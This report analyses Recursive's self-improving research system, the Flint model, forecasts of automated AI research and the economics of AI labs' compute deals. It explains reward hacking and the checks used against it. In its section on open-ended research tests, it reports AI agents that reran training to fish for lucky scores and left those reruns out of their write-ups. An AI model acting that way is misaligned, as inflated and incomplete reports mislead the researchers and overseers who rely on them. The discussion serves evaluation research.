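The system came first in all four of the benchmark's categories, but its margins varied widely. In one category it raised the best score from 0.746 to 0.761, closing 6% of the gap to 1.0. In another it raised the best score from 0.637 to 0.724, closing 24% of the gap. Among the competitors, doubleAI averaged 0.690 and Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, averaged 0.564.

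The kernel result has the most obvious practical value of the three. Socher said some large clusters use only about 30% of their chips' capacity when running certain kinds of model. Better kernels let the same chips do more work, which matters to Recursive because it is now paying for a lot of chips. According to Socher, the system found its kernels in a couple of days, and nobody on the team had spent a career writing them.

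All three results were records when Recursive announced them in June. Others can still submit solutions, so the records may since have been beaten.

Socher distinguished these results from recursive self-improvement (RSI), which would require the system to update its own training and supporting software. He said improving a small separate model is an important milestone, but "it's not actual RSI".

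### Checking for reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the intended task. A kernel might appear extremely fast, for instance, because it returns a stored answer instead of calculating one. Automated research is especially prone to this problem because the system tries many things and keeps whatever scores best. If the test has a flaw, the system is more likely to find it as it runs more experiments. Checks for reward hacking therefore become more important as Recursive buys more computing.

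Recursive chose benchmarks whose tests it could strengthen against cheating, and its system checks promising results for reward hacks before counting them as progress. It also published the programs its system produced so other researchers can look for problems. Recursive worked with Nvidia on the kernels, and Socher said that pretty much all of them passed. Nvidia is an investor in Recursive, but it also has good reason to prevent cheating on its own benchmark, and its engineers know the chips better than almost anyone.

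The community's best NanoChat program contained some minor reward hacks of its own. Recursive removed them before making its comparison, so the 0.9372 it reports as the previous best is its own measurement of the corrected program. The comparison is fair as long as the corrections didn't slow the program down unnecessarily. Anyone can repeat the test, which takes a few minutes on one chip.

These checks work well for problems like the June ones, where a program either gives the right answer quickly or does not. A claim that one model reasons better than another is much harder to check, because a model can do well on a reasoning test by having seen similar questions in training.

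### Flint

Flint, which Recursive released on 21 October, was a bigger test of the Eureka Machine than the June problems, because building a useful model involves collecting data, designing the model, training it and making it run well on ordinary computers.

#### A large model that does little work per word

Flint has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each token. This design, called a "mixture of experts", divides much of the model into small networks called experts and picks a few of them for each token. 杨 (2026) reports in *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that Flint has 256 experts and uses six at a time, plus one that always takes part.

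This suits a laptop because a model with fewer active parameters can write faster. The computer has to read the active parameters from memory to produce each token, and the time this takes usually limits its speed. The laptop still has to hold all 40 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

The Eureka Machine searched for the best balance between the total number of parameters and the number used for each token. It started from a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and tried experts of different sizes and in different arrangements. The final design has 14% more parameters in total but uses a sixth fewer for each token. Recursive says this version "was projected" to offer the best combination of speed and coding ability, so the company relied on a forecast, presumably because training every candidate at full size would have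 cost too much. The design is a well-supported choice among those the system tested, but there may be better ones it didn't try.

#### Making it fit on a laptop

Developers usually store each parameter with 16 bits (zeros or ones). At that size, Flint would take up about 80 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. "Quantization" stores the parameters less precisely, in this case with about 4 bits each. Constantin reports that, according to Socher, this work shrank Flint by 71% with almost no loss in quality. That brings it down to about 23 gigabytes.

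Quantization can make a model worse, so developers often leave its most sensitive parts, including the output layer, at higher precision. The output layer scores every possible next token. The Eureka Machine reduced this layer to 4 bits as well, because doing so saves more time in Flint than it would in most models. The computer reads the whole output layer for every token, and Flint uses so few parameters elsewhere that this layer makes up a large part of the total.

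To recover some lost accuracy, the system then trained the compressed model to imitate the original 16-bit version, a technique called distillation. The training used answers that the compressed model had generated in advance for a small, carefully chosen set of examples. It took slightly more than half as many steps as Recursive's standard method. The compressed version scores within 0.7 points of the original across the company's benchmarks.

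#### Faster kernels

The Eureka Machine also wrote kernels for running Flint on Apple's and Nvidia's chips, a task similar to its work on SOL-ExecBench. A computer normally runs a long series of separate kernels to produce one token, and starting each one takes a little time. For Apple's M4 and M5 chips, the system combined the whole series into a single kernel.

According to Constantin, Nvidia said that the new kernels made Flint 55% faster on its RTX Spark computers without changing the model. If the 156 tokens per second that 杨 reports for those machines includes this gain, Flint would have run at about 100 without the kernels. Nvidia's figure is probably the best evidence that the skills from the June tests carried over to a real product, because it comes from another company and measures the effect of the kernels alone.

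#### How well it codes, and how fast

Recursive reports that Flint beats every other mixture-of-experts model with fewer than 50 billion parameters on three tests of coding agents. In two of them, SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro v2, a model must fix faults in real software, which is then run to check the repair. In the third, Terminal-Bench 2.1, a model must carry out tasks by typing commands. 杨 reports that Flint scored 89.7% on SWE-Bench Pro v2 and also had the highest score in the comparison on IFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions.

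Recursive averaged at least five attempts at each of the coding-agent tasks. It cut off internet access for the two SWE-Bench tests, and on Terminal-Bench it counted an answer as a failure if Flint had found the solution online. These rules are sensible, because a model could otherwise get a good score by looking up published benchmark answers.

Flint produces more than 125 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip and more than 150 on an RTX Spark, at least in short conversations. Recursive says this is up to twice as fast as similar models. It also says that Flint codes about as well as "dense" models with 25 to 40 billion parameters and runs more than five times as fast. Dense models use all their parameters for every token.

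In an outside comparison on SvelteBench, a test of code for building web pages, the compressed version of Flint scored 92.2%. Two dense models that people can run on their own computers, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 31 billion, each scored 93.3%. Most scores on the list are about 1.1 points apart, so this difference is probably a single answer. Flint produced 27.6 tokens per second, compared with 9.1 for Qwen and 3.6 for Gemma. If all three ran on the same computer, Flint was three times as fast as Qwen and nearly eight times as fast as Gemma. Recursive's claim of "more than five times" falls between the two.

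On the same list, 31 models scored 100% in coding, and a smaller mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, scored exactly the same as Flint. Flint ran at 27.6 tokens per second, far below Recursive's figure. The tester used Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and perhaps a slower computer. Recursive has released its own program, rec, which it tuned for Flint on certain Apple chips, so people who use other software may not get the speeds that Recursive advertises.

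Recursive advises Flint's users to break complex work into smaller tasks with explicit instructions, and warns that it may need more guidance than they are used to. Flint isn't a replacement for the largest coding models, and Recursive doesn't present it as one. Flint's main attractions are that it is free, works offline and keeps users' code on their own machines.

A new version, Flint 1.1, was out by early December. Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that follows models people can run at home, describes files for it in *「Flint-v1.1-GGUF」コーディングエージェント向けMoEモデル* (2026). The files come from ggml-org, the group behind the widely used program llama.cpp. Version 1.1 is still a mixture-of-experts model for coding agents. The site recommends at least 32 gigabytes of graphics memory. This is consistent with the compressed original's size of about 23 gigabytes, since a computer also needs room for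 the text it is working on.

### How much of Flint did the system build?

Constantin's headline describes Flint as "largely built by its own AI", which goes further than Recursive's claim that the system helped with nearly every part. The system's role is clearest in the search for Flint's design, the compression method and the kernels, where Recursive credits it with particular decisions, such as reducing the output layer to 4 bits. In each area, the system could try a change and quickly measure its effect on speed or accuracy, much as it did in June. Recursive says the system also contributed to Flint's data, training methods and infrastructure, but describes that work in much less detail.

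People set the project's direction by deciding to build a coding model for laptops and choosing which benchmarks it should do well on. They probably also decided to look for a design with few active parameters, since Recursive presents this as the starting point of the search. The Eureka Machine then worked out how to achieve these aims. Dividing the work this way would save a small team a great deal of time, but someone would still need to know what is worth building.

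The time the system saved is harder to estimate. Recursive built Flint from scratch in under four months, which is quick for such a small company but not, by itself, evidence of a breakthrough in automation. Poolside trained and released Laguna, which is about three times as large, in 60 days, not counting its preparations. The best test would be to have similar teams build the same model with and without the Eureka Machine, but that would be expensive.

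### How much computing did Flint take?

In its account of how it built Flint, Recursive doesn't say how much computing it used or whose machines it ran on. If the work took under four months and ended with the release, it began no earlier than late June, about five weeks before the AWS deal, so most of it could have run on AWS. But Recursive already had access to chips for its June tests and may have kept using them.

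A comparison with Laguna gives a rough estimate of the computing used to train Flint. Training compute depends mainly on the number of active parameters and the amount of training text. Flint has 2.5 billion active parameters and Laguna has about 8 billion, so Flint needed about 31% as much computing if Recursive used the same amount of text and trained just as efficiently. Laguna took up to 5.9 million GPU-hours, so Flint would have taken up to about 1.8 million. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost up to about $5.5 million, or 1.3% of the AWS contract.

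The true figure could easily be half or twice as much, because developers differ widely in how much text they use. The estimate also leaves out the Eureka Machine's experiments for Flint. A company that wants to replace researchers' work with computing might well spend more on these experiments than on training the finished model.

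## Will buying more computing make the improvements compound?

More computing will let Recursive run more experiments, but nobody has shown that its improvements compound, with each one making the next easier to find. In public tests, AI agents improve AI programs quickly at first and then much more slowly. The best evidence that AI can speed up a whole lab comes from Anthropic, where AI may already have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

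### The argument for buying early

The case for spending so much so soon, as The Next Web describes it, is that computing bought early buys an advantage that grows if each loop makes the next one better. This depends on four premises:

1. Recursive's system can find real improvements to AI.
2. Those improvements make later research cheaper or better.
3. The system gets better at finding improvements at least as fast as the remaining ones get harder to find.
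4. Extra computing speeds up the cycle.

Recursive's June results and Flint are good evidence that the system can find real improvements, at least where a quick test gives a clear score. Some of them, such as the faster kernels, also make later research cheaper. That alone is a reason to start early, because an earlier discovery lowers the cost of more experiments. If Recursive spends its $410 million evenly over three years, a discovery that cuts the cost of experiments by 10% would save about $40 million if made after one month, but about $7 million if made after 30 months.

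Such a saving is useful, but it compounds only if the attempts it funds produce enough new savings to fund still more attempts. That depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find and how much extra computing helps.

### What compounding requires

Suppose the first research cycle makes the system 10% more productive, and each later gain is 0.8 times the one before, so the next two are 8% and 6.4%. The gains multiply, so after three cycles productivity is 1.10 × 1.08 × 1.064, or about 1.26, times its starting level. It never exceeds about 1.63 times that level, however many cycles follow. If every cycle gains 10%, productivity grows exponentially. If each gain is a little larger than the last, it grows faster than exponentially.

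| Size of each gain | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles | After 20 cycles | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times the last | 1.38 | 1.54 | 1.62 | Levels off near 1.63 |
| Same as the last | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 | Exponential growth |
| 1.1 times the last | 1.78 | 4.36 | 134 | Faster than exponential |

After two cycles, the totals in the three cases are 1.19, 1.21 and 1.22, so a company that has been through only a few cycles can't tell which case it is in. Recursive's record so far, three benchmark results and a small model, would fit any of them.

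More computing may shorten each cycle without changing the size of the gains. If twice as many chips halved the length of a cycle, Recursive would reach 1.54 in half the time, but the limit would still be 1.63. The limit would rise only if the extra chips made the gains larger, for instance by letting the system test ideas that previously required too much computing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the same condition using an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Here the input is the quality of existing algorithms, and the output is the rate at which new algorithmic improvements arrive. If making existing algorithms 1% better raises that rate by less than 1%, growth fizzles out. If the rate rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by more,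 progress accelerates by itself.

That figure is the sum of two effects. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does better research. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5. If 1% better algorithms raise AI capability by 0.7%, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.8%, the effect through AI is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The total is 1.06, just enough for progress to accelerate. If 1% more capability sped up research by only 0.7%, the total would be 0.99 and progress would gradually slow.

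Recursive's improvements compound only if its research would keep speeding up after the company stopped adding people and computing power. If research speeds up because the company keeps signing larger contracts, that is ordinary growth paid for by investors.

### Do improvements get harder to find?

Prime Intellect's 153 runs with 18 AI models show unusually clearly how a search slows down. The agents worked on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Each run had eight Nvidia H200 chips and no internet access, so the agents could not look up other people's solutions. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps to reach the target quality, and the best human-led entry needed 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times with random seeds it could not change, and the average had to beat the target by a margin that would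 occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap. The table shows the best runs of four models, with rates of progress calculated from the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Length of run | Experiments | Share of gap closed | Steps saved on first day | Steps saved per day afterwards |
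|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 8.7 days | 811 | 82% | 280 | 37 |
| Opus 5 | 2.9 days | 292 | 54% | 245 | 66 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.0 days | 427 | 39% | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 days | 963 | 36% | 130 | 23 |

Fable 5 saved about as many steps in its first day as in the next seven and a half days. At $3 per GPU-hour, saving the first 280 steps cost $576 in computing, and saving the next 284 cost about $4,400. The slowdown may look somewhat sharper than it was, because Prime Intellect usually picked the most promising run after 24 hours and continued that one, which favors runs with a lucky first day.

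The models did not improve during these runs, so the results show how fast the problem gets harder when the researcher stays the same. For progress to compound, a system like Recursive's would have to improve its own searching fast enough to offset that slowdown. New models do help, since GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36% of the gap and GPT-5.5 closed only 8%. But OpenAI made that advance with a large staff and far more computing than any of these runs used.

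Prime Intellect also found no fundamentally new method in any run. The techniques behind the best results all resembled ones in the research literature. A lab can make a lot of progress by recombining known ideas, but useful untried combinations presumably become scarcer unless someone adds new ideas.

Over longer periods, AI research has progressed quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. But research effort also grew quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Ideas may therefore have been getting harder to find even while progress was rapid.

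To separate the two, economists estimate the "returns" to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. The threshold is one. When AI does the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the effort it supplies from the same chips. With returns of one, each doubling of effort therefore raises efficiency enough to double effort again.

Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, which means doubling the effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the two times needed. The 95% range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Earlier estimates that Tadepalli collected have central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The language model estimate is the most relevant to Recursive and the most favorable, but its range starts at 1.07, just above one.

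Tadepalli's condition requires AI both to become efficient fast enough and to take over research tasks fast enough that the ones left to people don't delay the rest. The second requirement looks easier to meet. In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain numbers, AI took over tasks fast enough in 85%, became efficient fast enough in 56%, and did both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the last figure as the probability of runaway progress, because the inputs are too noisy. The model also covers only the computing that runs AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of computing for experiments or training, so the real requirements are probably stricter.

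Cunningham and colleagues reach a less favorable result with another method. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, based on what engineers report about the help they get from AI. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% and 4-fold at 15%. Their calculation is rough, and they find good evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so AI research could cross the threshold fairly soon.

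### How far agents can substitute for computing

Research needs both computing for experiments and labor to design and interpret them, whether people or agents supply the labor. If agents become much cheaper while the number of chips stays the same, the result depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. Economists often describe this with a "constant elasticity of substitution" model:

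Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, K is the computing available for experiments, and L is research labor, with K and L weighted equally. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is one, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. If labor, L, rises to 10 while K stays at 1, and the elasticity is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8.

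| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Below one, then, labor eventually stops helping. A million brilliant agents would mostly be waiting for chips.

The purchase from AWS avoids this problem at first because the same chips can run agents or experiments. Doubling the number of chips can double both, which in this model doubles research output at any elasticity. The problem comes later, if Recursive wants better agents to keep speeding up research on the same chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, no improvement in the agents could more than double output. Recursive could raise this limit by moving chips from agents to experiments as the agents needed fewer chips. If half its chips had been running agents, output could rise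 to at most four times its starting level instead of two.

#### Why estimates of the elasticity disagree

The main direct estimates, from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), support opposite conclusions. The economists studied how the mix of computing and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. Their data covered 2014 to 2024 and contained 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

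One version of the model treats all research computing alike. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the labs shifted toward it so strongly that the estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and labor is 2.58. If the two have equal weights in the model, ten times the labor with the same computing would produce 4.6 times the output. On this view, good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments or running smaller ones.

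The other version counts how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The labs kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that extra staff could not replace them. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

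The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most cases, so they assumed that every lab in every year spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the version with near-full-size experiments, because it implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

Tadepalli's more recent paper uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. At 0.61, ten times the labor gives 2.1 times the output, and unlimited labor gives three times. But the paper assumes this figure, taking it from a model of the wider economy, and uses it to describe how far AI researchers can replace human ones across different tasks, not how well researchers can replace experiments.

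Which estimate applies to Recursive probably depends on what it tries to build. Its five-minute training tests and a laptop model such as Flint don't require experiments on the scale of the largest models, so the higher estimate seems to fit its current work better. If the company tries to match the large labs' best models, the lower estimate becomes more relevant.

The same distinction affects the best reply to worries about bottlenecks, which is that efficiency gains reduce the computing later experiments need. If Recursive keeps working on models of about the same size, a training method that halves the computing needed for each experiment lets it run twice as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for research experiments and full-size training runs in the same proportion. A lab that uses its savings to train larger models can therefore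 run no more near-full-size experiments than before.

#### What more chips can't speed up

Some parts of a research cycle take time regardless of how fast the agents are. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始"自我改进"，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process that can't go faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If agents spend two days writing code and planning, and training then takes eight days, making the agents ten times as fast cuts the cycle from ten days to 8.2, a speed-up of only 1.2 times. More chips can shorten the training, but with diminishing returns, because chips working on one model have to keep exchanging results.

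Running more experiments also helps less than choosing them well. In Prime Intellect's test, Opus 5 closed more of the gap with 292 experiments than GPT-5.6 Sol did with 963. The models mostly found the same ideas, but the strongest models repeated borderline tests, retried ideas that had failed earlier and removed changes that no longer helped. Fable 5 eventually tested pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together.

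*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments. On eight research problems, the model being tested decides which experiments to run and a separate coding agent carries them out, so the model's programming ability doesn't affect the result. Models score higher the less computing they need to match a human expert. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, and the best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing as it did (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). If Recursive's system chose experiments that well, its $410 million would go as far as $943 million spent on experiments that a good human researcher chose.

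The trend is even more favorable to Recursive. The advantage in computing has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores still double roughly every 15 months, as before. So the computing that models need to reach a given result is falling quickly, while their best results are improving much more slowly. The experiments were also small, limited to 40 H100-hours, and Sherburn gave the models the problems to solve.

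### Tests of open-ended research

In the long run, Recursive's argument depends on its system inventing new methods as well as improving known ones. Otherwise, people will eventually have to supply the new methods. Epoch AI designed a test called InnovationEval to find out whether agents can invent them on their own.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to each invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $9,000 at $3 an hour, and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method researchers had recently published in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It chose models that had never seen the paper on that method.

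Neither model came close to the human method's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, apparently by copying older techniques, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and leaving out gains that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents also reran almost identical training runs and reported the luckiest scores. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing, although it wrote in its working notes that they were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A larger computing budget could make this worse, because an agent that can do more reruns can report a more inflated score. If the variation between runs follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 identical runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above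 average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

At $3 an hour, Recursive's contract would pay for about 45,000 attempts of this size. Some might well succeed, but Recursive would have to work out which. If each attempt took one person a working day to check, the company's 25 employees would need about seven years to check them all. The company would therefore have to automate most of the checking.

Newer models did somewhat better, but their scores don't show more originality. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had evidently memorized in training. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. So agents had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they already knew it.

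*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, summarized in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), found something similar. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Among other problems, the agents managed their resources badly and misjudged what was good enough to publish and when to go back and try another approach.

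Recursive could reasonably reply that these studies tested general-purpose agents, while its own system is built for research, keeps several lines of work going and checks promising results for cheating. It could also reply that the samples are tiny, with one method in Epoch AI's study and two papers in the other. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. But Recursive hasn't published a result of this open-ended kind, so there is no evidence yet that its system can do what these agents could not.

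### Are the large labs already speeding up?

If AI's improvements to AI are starting to compound anywhere, it is most likely at the largest labs, which have the best models and the most chips. Those labs' reports conflict on whether this is happening.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One of its new models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing and more investment in its organization. This supports the simple case for buying chips, that more computing produces better models, but not the idea that the improvements compound.

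DeepMind's figures also show that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of AI's role in research. 虎嗅网 reports that by September AI had completed 91.3% of the lab's code changes. Yet agents did only 11.9% of the finished contributions with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people set the direction, corrected mistakes or rewrote parts of the work.

Less than two months later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded far more enthusiastic. In an interview published by the Financial Times on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, according to the summary in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four versions in five weeks.

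Both accounts may be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a great deal while only keeping progress at its usual rate. Things may also have changed in the autumn, but the number of releases is weak evidence of a change, because the four models offered different balances of speed and depth, and a lab can release several variants of the same underlying work. October's finding deserves more weight because it came from measurements over time.

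The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR studied Anthropic at the company's request and estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, concludes from this that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. With METR's full range and the same 80%, it could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4.

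Lifland and colleagues point out that speeding up all progress by 1.7 times is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the substitution model, with computing fixed and equal weights, 1.7 times the output takes 2.6 times the labor at an elasticity of 2, 2.9 times at 1, and 5.7 times at 0.5. If METR is right, AI must already be doing a lot of useful research at Anthropic, and a shortage of computing hasn't cancelled the benefit.

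Sceptics have good reason to be cautious about the estimate. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. METR saw the evidence, so its estimate deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

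Even a true speed-up of 1.7 times might happen only once. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". Anthropic's progress could also settle at the new rate, as it would if agents had taken over the easier half of research and then got stuck on the rest. METR would need to repeat the measurement to see whether AI's contribution had kept growing.

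### Forecasts of automated AI research

The METR report has changed some forecasts sharply. In August the AI Futures Project wrote that its expectations had barely moved, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Even the group's most aggressive forecast at the time gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. By November all the update's contributors expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as the point at which a lab would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI ones.

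Most of the methods they used point to 2027 or the first half of 2028. Extending the recent trend in research judgment, even with no further speedup from automation, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Extending what staff report about AI's help with their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, but a later date if AI's contribution in May was already 1.2 times, since that implies slower growth between the two figures.

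These methods agree partly because they share evidence. METR's report was the largest influence on the group, and several of the calculations also use data from Anthropic. The model had also just failed to predict the development that prompted its revision. The revision was therefore reasonable, but the new dates should be treated with some caution.

Some other forecasters have shifted their views in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

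The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a November debate, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. This fits Erdil's earlier research, including the chess estimate of 0.83, which is below the level at which improvements compound. Those who expect a faster takeoff can argue that chess programs are a poor guide to language models, for which the central estimate is more than twice as high.

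If the contract, signed in July 2026, runs for three years, it will end in mid-2029. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, automated research will take off during that period, and the chips could be worth far more than Recursive paid for them, although Anthropic and its rivals would have the same kind of AI and many times as much computing. On Erdil's median forecast, the contract would end about a decade before full automation, and Recursive would have to justify the $410 million by the ordinary value of what its system finds during the contract.

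## How does the deal compare with the way other AI labs pay for computing?

Recursive has to pay for its computing itself, while many other AI labs buy theirs from companies that also invest in them. The contract is tiny by the standards of the largest labs. At the rate Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in May 2026, $410 million would cover about ten days. But Recursive had already raised enough money to pay its whole bill when it signed, while OpenAI and Anthropic had not raised enough to pay theirs.

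### Who carries the risk

Recursive's deal with AWS is a plain purchase, in which the lab pays the supplier in cash and the supplier owns no part of the lab. The lab carries most of the risk, because it owes the money even if its research fails. The supplier's main risk is that the lab goes bankrupt before paying. Nvidia, AMD's venture arm and Alphabet's GV own stakes in Recursive, but Amazon does not.

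Other suppliers buy shares in the labs that spend money on their chips or data centers. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing contract with AWS. Amazon takes on more risk this way, since it would lose both an investment and a customer if OpenAI failed. OpenAI faces some risk too, because Amazon paid only $15 billion up front, and the other $35 billion may depend on OpenAI selling shares to the public or reaching an undefined "AGI milestone", meaning some level of human-like general ability.

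A supplier can also provide computing in return for equity instead of cash. If AWS had given Recursive $410 million of computing for shares at the May valuation, it would own about 8% of the company, and Recursive would still have its $650 million. If Recursive then failed, AWS would have received nothing for the computing. If Recursive became ten times as valuable, AWS's shares would be worth $4.1 billion, and the other shareholders would have given up that much for $410 million of computing.

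It is not always clear which arrangement a lab has. On 27 July, the day before Recursive announced its contract, Nvidia said it was investing in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the lab that former OpenAI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. SSI will get access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, which will increase its computing power about tenfold. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the deal is worth several billion dollars. SSI may be paying cash for the chips, or Nvidia may be counting them as part of its investment.

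Banks and other companies sometimes take on part of the risk. Forkast describes a deal in which a company set up for the purpose buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders rely on the credit of the chip designer Broadcom, not Anthropic's. In another deal, a $1.3 billion letter of credit from J.P. Morgan protects against the failure of a seven-month-old startup. Recursive was about as young when it signed with AWS, so AWS may have asked for protection too, such as a large advance payment.

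### How the sizes compare

Among the buyers whose terms are public, Reflection AI, a startup that builds open models, is the closest to Recursive in size. It agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That comes to about $6.3 billion over 42 months, a total Quartz (2026) also gives. At that rate, Recursive would spend everything it raised in May in a little over four months.

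The largest labs spend far more. Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic has since bought more capacity. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that the bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Anthropic has also promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036.

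OpenAI signed its first contract with AWS in November 2025, for $38 billion. It covers "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia chips, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025). A $100 billion extension brings OpenAI's commitment to AWS to $138 billion, about 337 times Recursive's.

| Customer and supplier | Reported total | Cost per month | How long $410 million would last |
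|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive and AWS | $410 million | $11.4 million, if the contract runs three years | Three years |
| Reflection and SpaceX | $6.3 billion | $150 million | 83 days |
| Anthropic and Amazon | At least $110 billion | $917 million on average | 14 days |
| OpenAI and AWS, extension only | $100 billion | $1.04 billion on average | 12 days |
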